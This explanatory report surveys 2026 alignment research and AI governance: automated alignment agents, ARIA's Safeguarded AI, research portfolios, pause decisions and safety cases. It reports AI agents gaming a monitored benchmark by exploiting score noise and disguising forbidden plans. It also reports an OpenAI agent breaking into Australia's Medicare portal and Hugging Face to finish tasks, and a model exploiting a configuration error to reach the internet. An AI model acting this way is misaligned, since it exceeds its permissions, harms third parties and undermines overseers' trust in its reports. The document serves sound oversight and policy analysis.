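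Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated adversarial conversations. Optimising a single benchmark did not produce gains that generalised.

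Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 safety researchers who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. However, the 20% is an average over the human proposals, while the 85% comes from the best method in each search. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

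The people also had only one attempt and saw no results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If all the methods were equally good and the scoring error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

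A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged method. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating that the monitor caught.

### What the scores can miss

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the 65% is a Petri score, which is what Sonnet was optimising. The released model's training also had to serve purposes beyond the ten failures in this test.

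Researchers have no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Future agents could optimise against such tests, but only because the incidents exposed the behaviour first. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

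*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why a series of better scores may not mean that a model is safe. Researchers eventually have to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. No benchmark measures this directly, so someone has to judge what proxy measures reveal about it and whether several reassuring results share the same weakness.

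Human judgement may be systematically wrong on such questions. If so, training agents to win human approval would concentrate their mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute conclude that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent intended sabotage.

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to start with failures that benchmarks can measure. Starting there makes their experiment safer, but their success therefore provides little evidence about the judgements that most worry Bowkis and colleagues.

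### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and related to the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, is the clearest example of a research agenda under the control framing. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in settings such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

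The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand and moved the money into tools for modelling and proof. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary skills to arrive without that strand. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

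ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's total backing at £59 million. It also reports that ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. One reason was that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

Much of the money in ARIA's programme funds work on ways for people and AI agents to write models, specifications and proofs together. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism. Ammann wants the resulting languages to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty, so the programme also draws on the robust framing.

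The programme relies on certificates, mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are easier to check. In the example of the engineers whose corrections halved their agent's excess boldness every week, the certificate is the square of the deviation. It falls to a quarter of its previous value each week, wherever it starts, which proves that the deviation shrinks towards zero. A quantity that always falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Writing one by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid may be infeasible, but an AI system could search for one and a small trusted program could check it.

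Dalrymple argues that such a checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because a proof has to cover every case, not only the tested ones. An AI system could still exploit a weak specification. If the company's specification requires only that a backup file exists, an empty file satisfies it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals, combines proofs with attacks. Three to six teams will build security software in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, they spend six weeks building and proving, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the last week goes to reviewing the attacks and choosing the next target. The attacks provide feedback on the specification, which the proofs assume is correct.

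This also gives ARIA a way to measure progress. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. The programme is working if AI lets a small team verify much larger components and the attackers find fewer ways in. ARIA is still recruiting teams to build software, and the current round of applications closes on 31 October 2026.

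Safeguarded AI now concentrates on verifying software and other systems that AI helps to produce, not on proving that a general-purpose AI system is aligned. A verified firewall could help contain the company's agent whatever its goals, but would not reveal them. Ammann also lists how much AI can help the programme as an open question. The answer depends on how aligned and reliable the models are.

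### How published agendas divide the field

Broader agendas rarely sort research by mathematical framing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. It defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary, often in a feedback loop. This is close to what engineers mean by control, and it raises the same question of what to count as the plant. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons could be part of the system's design or part of the loop that controls it.

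In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues keep these areas and add societal resilience as a fourth. They moved it out of the control section because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that preventing harm was not enough. They also prioritise checking oversight when developers use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Resilience suits the robust framing because some measures work under several explanations of the danger. For example, patching software faster helps against both criminals and misaligned agents.

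The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds researchers from several disciplines and encourages them to express parts of alignment as well-posed problems in the terms of their own fields. It also looks for methods that compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work too complex for them to check directly, may fail to detect that a model has learned a shortcut. Methods for examining the model's internals might catch this.

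### The case for a portfolio

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained the reasoning behind this breadth in an October 2025 talk, where he described two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", alignment is a security problem, and a capable system will exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. In "Basinland", alignment is more like navigation. If training starts close enough to good behaviour, automated methods can bring the model the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can combine into one that works.

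Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. Automated researchers would be very useful in Basinland, but in Adversaria their methods might pass every test until a model was capable enough to exploit what the tests missed. Success on small models is therefore likely in both worlds and does little to distinguish them. Irving suggested favouring research that would reveal which world we are in, and techniques that would help in either, such as interpretability.

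Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to divide between two approaches, one that can work only in Basinland and another that can work only in Adversaria. Each grant has an independent 20% chance of making its approach succeed in the world where that approach can work.

| Grants for Basinland / Adversaria | Chance of success in Basinland | Chance of success in Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 89% | 0% |
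| 8 / 2 | 83% | 36% |
| 5 / 5 | 67% | 67% |

The even split has the best worst case. A funder that only wants to maximise the chance of success should also divide the money unless it is at least about 88% sure of one world, because the tenth grant to an approach adds much less than the first. At 80% confidence in Basinland, the best division is eight grants and two. Spreading the money therefore doesn't require a worst-case rule, although the argument for spreading it is stronger if the funder's advisers can't agree on a probability.

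Spreading research effort across several approaches helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three approaches that each have a 30% chance of working give a 66% chance that at least one works if they are independent, but only 30% if all three depend on the same assumption. Counting projects can therefore overstate how varied a research agenda is. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, so they were mostly variations on one approach. A better mix might include training against benchmarks, which fails if the benchmarks miss something; verified containment, which fails if the specification does; and assistance games, which fail if the agent's prior excludes the true objective.

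### Worley's preference for missed opportunities

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, responds more cautiously to the same uncertainty. He expects highly capable AI to lead either to enormous benefits or to catastrophe, with little in between, so trusting a method that fails would be far worse than ignoring one that would have worked. When researchers must assume something they cannot establish, he recommends the assumption least likely to create false confidence.

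Worley's example is whether moral facts exist. A system designed to assume they do might wrongly treat the Golden Rule as a moral fact. Suppose Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. The system could infer that Alice must not want cake, since she doesn't want others to have it, and likewise that Bob must not want pie. It would then disappoint both, although their wishes never conflicted. Worley prefers a system that leaves the question open, because it can learn from what it finds in either case.

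This preference still allows funders to support ideas that seem unlikely to work, as long as developers demand strong evidence before they use the results. Worley notes that researchers can reduce false confidence by trying fewer such ideas, which seems to count against a broad portfolio. But an idea that fails in research costs a grant, while one that fails in a deployed system could do far more harm.

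Worley also assumes that ignoring a workable method does comparatively little harm, mainly by delaying the benefits. As in the developer's release decision, waiting could do much more harm if a careless rival doesn't wait too.

### Starving the best approach

The main objection to spreading money is that it may leave the most promising approach with too little. In the example with ten grants, every grant improved the chance of success. If an approach needed at least eight grants to achieve anything, an even split would fail in both worlds, and the funder would have to choose one approach. Research that depends on expensive training runs may have such a minimum, while a theorist can often make progress with one grant.

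ARIA deliberately concentrates money within its programmes. Time limits force its directors to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising leads, according to ARIA (2026). A funder can also keep a broad portfolio by spreading money across several programmes and letting each director concentrate their share.

This works less well when funders compare approaches that produce evidence at different speeds. An automated researcher can show a better score after 30 minutes of training, while a new theory of specifications may take years to produce anything useful. A funder that follows the latest results will tend to move money towards work that improves benchmark scores, even if we live in Adversaria. It could avoid this by reserving a share of its budget for slower approaches and judging them against their own milestones.

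## What each framing implies for public policy

Governments mostly set rules for the companies that run AI systems, and the companies adapt to those rules. Lawmakers who see alignment as optimisation will tend to weigh costs against benefits and write numerical thresholds. The control framing leads to monitoring, incident reports and a power to slow or stop development. A government that uses robust decision-making to deal with deep uncertainty would look for measures that work in many possible futures, and decide in advance what would make it change course.

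### Costs, benefits and thresholds

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country should maximise AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI at once, gains 100 a year and loses 40 a year to incidents. Another starts two years later, gains the same and loses only 20. The late starter catches up eight years after the first country's adoption and then stays ahead. Jackson's four scenarios are hypothetical, and he leaves out how gains and losses fall on different groups within a country, so the total can look good even if one group collects the gains and another suffers the accidents.

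A regulator needs probabilities to apply the same test to a single rule. Suppose compulsory testing of new agents costs developers $50 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would cost $10 billion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of the accident by at least half a percentage point. Experience could not confirm such a reduction in time to be useful, because a fall from 1% to 0.5% would mean one expected accident every two centuries instead of one per century. The calculation shows how large a reduction supporters of the rule have to believe in, but they still have to defend that belief in some other way.

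A threshold lets officials make the difficult judgement once, when they write the rule, and afterwards they only have to measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The proposed measure is perplexity, alongside other evaluations.

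Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

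Perplexity is hard to compare across models, probably in part because they divide text into different tokens. If one model splits a page into 100 tokens and another splits it into 200, they can give the whole page the same probability and still have perplexities of 16 and 4. Regulators could fix this by measuring perplexity per character. A bigger problem is that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. A company near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and let the model reason for longer, which would make it more capable at the same perplexity. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Other evaluations would catch some of the gains, particularly if the company couldn't choose the evaluations.

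### Eighty-four days

Control depends on measurements, and governments get many of theirs from the companies they want to control. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the agent trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute. The agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

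The dates below come from Information Age and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 30 days |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | About 36 hours |
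| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber authority | 4 days |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 4 days |

More than half of the delay came before anyone noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only when reviewing past agent runs, and the government's own systems missed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

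OpenAI said it spent the next 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that under the company's new framework for publishing such incidents, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible.

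A legal deadline could shorten those 30 days. If the law required a brief warning within three days of discovery and a full account later, a company would not have to finish investigating before it told anyone. A deadline would not shorten the first 54 days, which would take better monitoring. During those 54 days, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach in June, it might have learned before the Hugging Face attack in July that its agents would break into outside systems to complete a task.

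In the earlier example of late corrections, an overseer with the reported delay of 84 days (12 weeks) could bring a problem under control only if it grew by less than about 8% a week. A habit that training keeps rewarding might grow like this, though a single break-in doesn't. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

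### A usable brake

Information is useful to an overseer only if someone can act on it. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The company acted after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

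OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

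These pauses show that a large developer can stop training at short notice and start again. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A regulator with the power to inspect repairs before training resumed could verify them.

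OpenAI's staff should now also pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring uses an estimated 20% of the computing power used by the activity it covers. False alarms also interrupt work. If the monitors raise 1,000 serious alerts, of which 10 are real, and staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time, they will stop work 109 times, 99 of them unnecessarily. Managers may then be tempted to make the monitors less sensitive.

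Competition makes a voluntary brake harder to use. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause, and a company's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 5 | −3 |
| Company carries on | 7 | 0 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whether its rival pauses or carries on, so both carry on and get 0, though both would get 5 if they paused together. A penalty of 4 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice in both cases. But the penalty only works if someone can detect which company carried on, and a measure that outsiders can't verify does little to help detect that.

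In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. One company can improve monitoring this way, but it can't coordinate a pause by itself.

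OpenAI's November proposal cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Amodei had presented legislative proposals on the pace of development a few hours earlier. Rival companies now agree to some extent that a shared way to slow development would be useful, but their proposals do not yet provide one.

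### Measures that work in many futures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that by 2030 progress in AI will have slowed, continued at its present rate or accelerated dramatically. A government that can't agree on the probabilities can still compare its options. Suppose it could introduce no new rules, require a licence for every large training run, or require incident reports now and licences only if serious incidents reach a stated number. In some common unit of benefit, the payoffs might be:

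| Option | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| Licences now | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reports now, licences if triggered | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The plan with a trigger is not the best option in any of these futures, but both maximin and minimax regret select it. Its worst payoff is 5 and its largest regret is 10. These figures assume that the trigger works in time. If a late trigger reduced the plan's payoff under accelerating progress from 10 to −30, both rules would select licences now.

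Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the general case for this kind of planning. He argues that relying on predictions in complex, deeply uncertain conditions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. As in his work on climate policy, he recommends combining analysis with deliberation.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They propose that, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down, the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes. They draw on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

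Resilience is useful whether progress is fast or slow. The military measures are less clearly robust, since a rival might see them as preparation for an attack. The strategy also puts no limit on the pace of development, so it would help least if AI improves faster than anyone can strengthen the systems around it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, focuses more on what happens after prevention fails. In their safety policies, companies set internal triggers, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability, but seldom tell other organisations what they would do next. In his example, a model copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, and the companies, cloud providers and agencies involved might have to discuss their responses for the first time during the crisis.

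He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel selects scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios and plans.

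Participants could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act when their triggers were met. International rules on disease outbreaks already require governments to report warning signs within set times. With an entry for "our agent has entered a government system", OpenAI could have known whom to contact in Canberra, and Services Australia might have checked the mailbox more than once a day.

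The registry suits deep uncertainty because organisations can agree on who should call whom without agreeing on how likely they are to need to. Mengesha admits that they might file plans they can't carry out, or mistake a filed plan for real preparation. He nevertheless claims that it is better to introduce imperfect mechanisms early than to wait for perfect ones. That is plausible for a contact list, which is cheap and easy to correct, but less so for a registry that makes governments feel prepared when they aren't.

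So far, this work consists mainly of arguments for robust planning, with little modelling. RAND uses Robust Decision Making for water, energy and coastal planning, where analysts can simulate how strategies perform. Mengesha recommends the method for AI but runs no model. The published summaries of Lempert's paper and the Rideout strategy mention no simulation either, and Jackson compares his four scenarios in narrative form.

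Supporters of exploratory modelling have proposed software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of futures. For example, it might combine a blockade of Taiwan, where companies make many of the most advanced chips, with different levels of chip stockpiles and different governments in office. In 2026 this was still a project proposal with no results. If somebody builds the model, governments will have to be careful about sharing it, because its omissions will affect everyone who relies on it.

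### Late triggers and withdrawn promises

The faster the danger grows and the longer the response takes, the earlier a trigger has to fire. Suppose the danger from AI agents doubles every four months and a government needs a year to pass a law. The government has to start when the danger is an eighth of the level it considers unacceptable. If the crucial report also arrives 84 days late, the trigger has to be set at about a thirteenth of that level. A trigger that low may fire when progress is about to slow down anyway, and each unnecessary alarm makes the next one less credible.

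Parliament could instead pass the law in advance and leave its powers unused until the trigger is reached. If officials could then act within a month, the trigger could be set at about half the unacceptable level, even with the same reporting delay. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the Medicare breach. Having powers ready before another incident would make the response much faster.

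The people who promised to act may also change their minds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies for halting development if safeguards are insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

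A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careless rival would carry on, a careful company that stops may lose influence without making anyone safer. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every company adopted this condition, nobody would have to pause in a close race. A promise to pause if rivals also pause avoids this problem, provided the companies can check on one another. Anthropic has not ruled out pausing on its own, and InfoCom reports that it later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

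Mengesha thinks companies resist fixed triggers partly because vague ones give them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. He also cites experiments in which people cooperated to avoid a climate catastrophe when they knew where the danger began, but stopped cooperating when they didn't know. Precise triggers may therefore be useful even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. Making them law would prevent a company from dropping them as soon as a rival caught up, although governments compete too and can repeal their laws.

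Some duties already have a legal basis. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices align with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice.

### Who has to prove what

A threshold rule often lets training continue until a test finds something dangerous, whereas a safety case requires developers to argue first that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

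OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation during training as well as before release. It states that this documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

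Shifting the burden of proof from critics to developers matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests find clear evidence of danger in 10% of planned training runs, clear evidence of safety in 60% and neither in the remaining 30%. If critics have to prove danger, 90% of the runs go ahead. If developers have to prove safety, only 60% do. The drawback of the second rule is that some of the additional runs it stops would have been harmless.

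According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines include several checks on the developer's argument. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the argument, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company has to start its plan for pausing all affected runs. It also has to notify affected third parties as soon as possible; not doing so was one of the failures in the Medicare case.

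The dissenting report is a good way to look for possibilities that the training team left out. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the run, so several vetoes may provide less protection than they seem to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. OpenAI could still relax these rules, as Anthropic did with its pledge. The burden of proof would survive competition only if a public body could reject a safety case and had staff who understood the case well enough to do so.

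That body could vary the proof it demands from decision to decision. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should happen without live internet access. For a run under those conditions, a developer could focus on proving that the containment works and that staff can stop the run. The developer would need a much broader case to release a model for anyone to download, because it could not undo the release.
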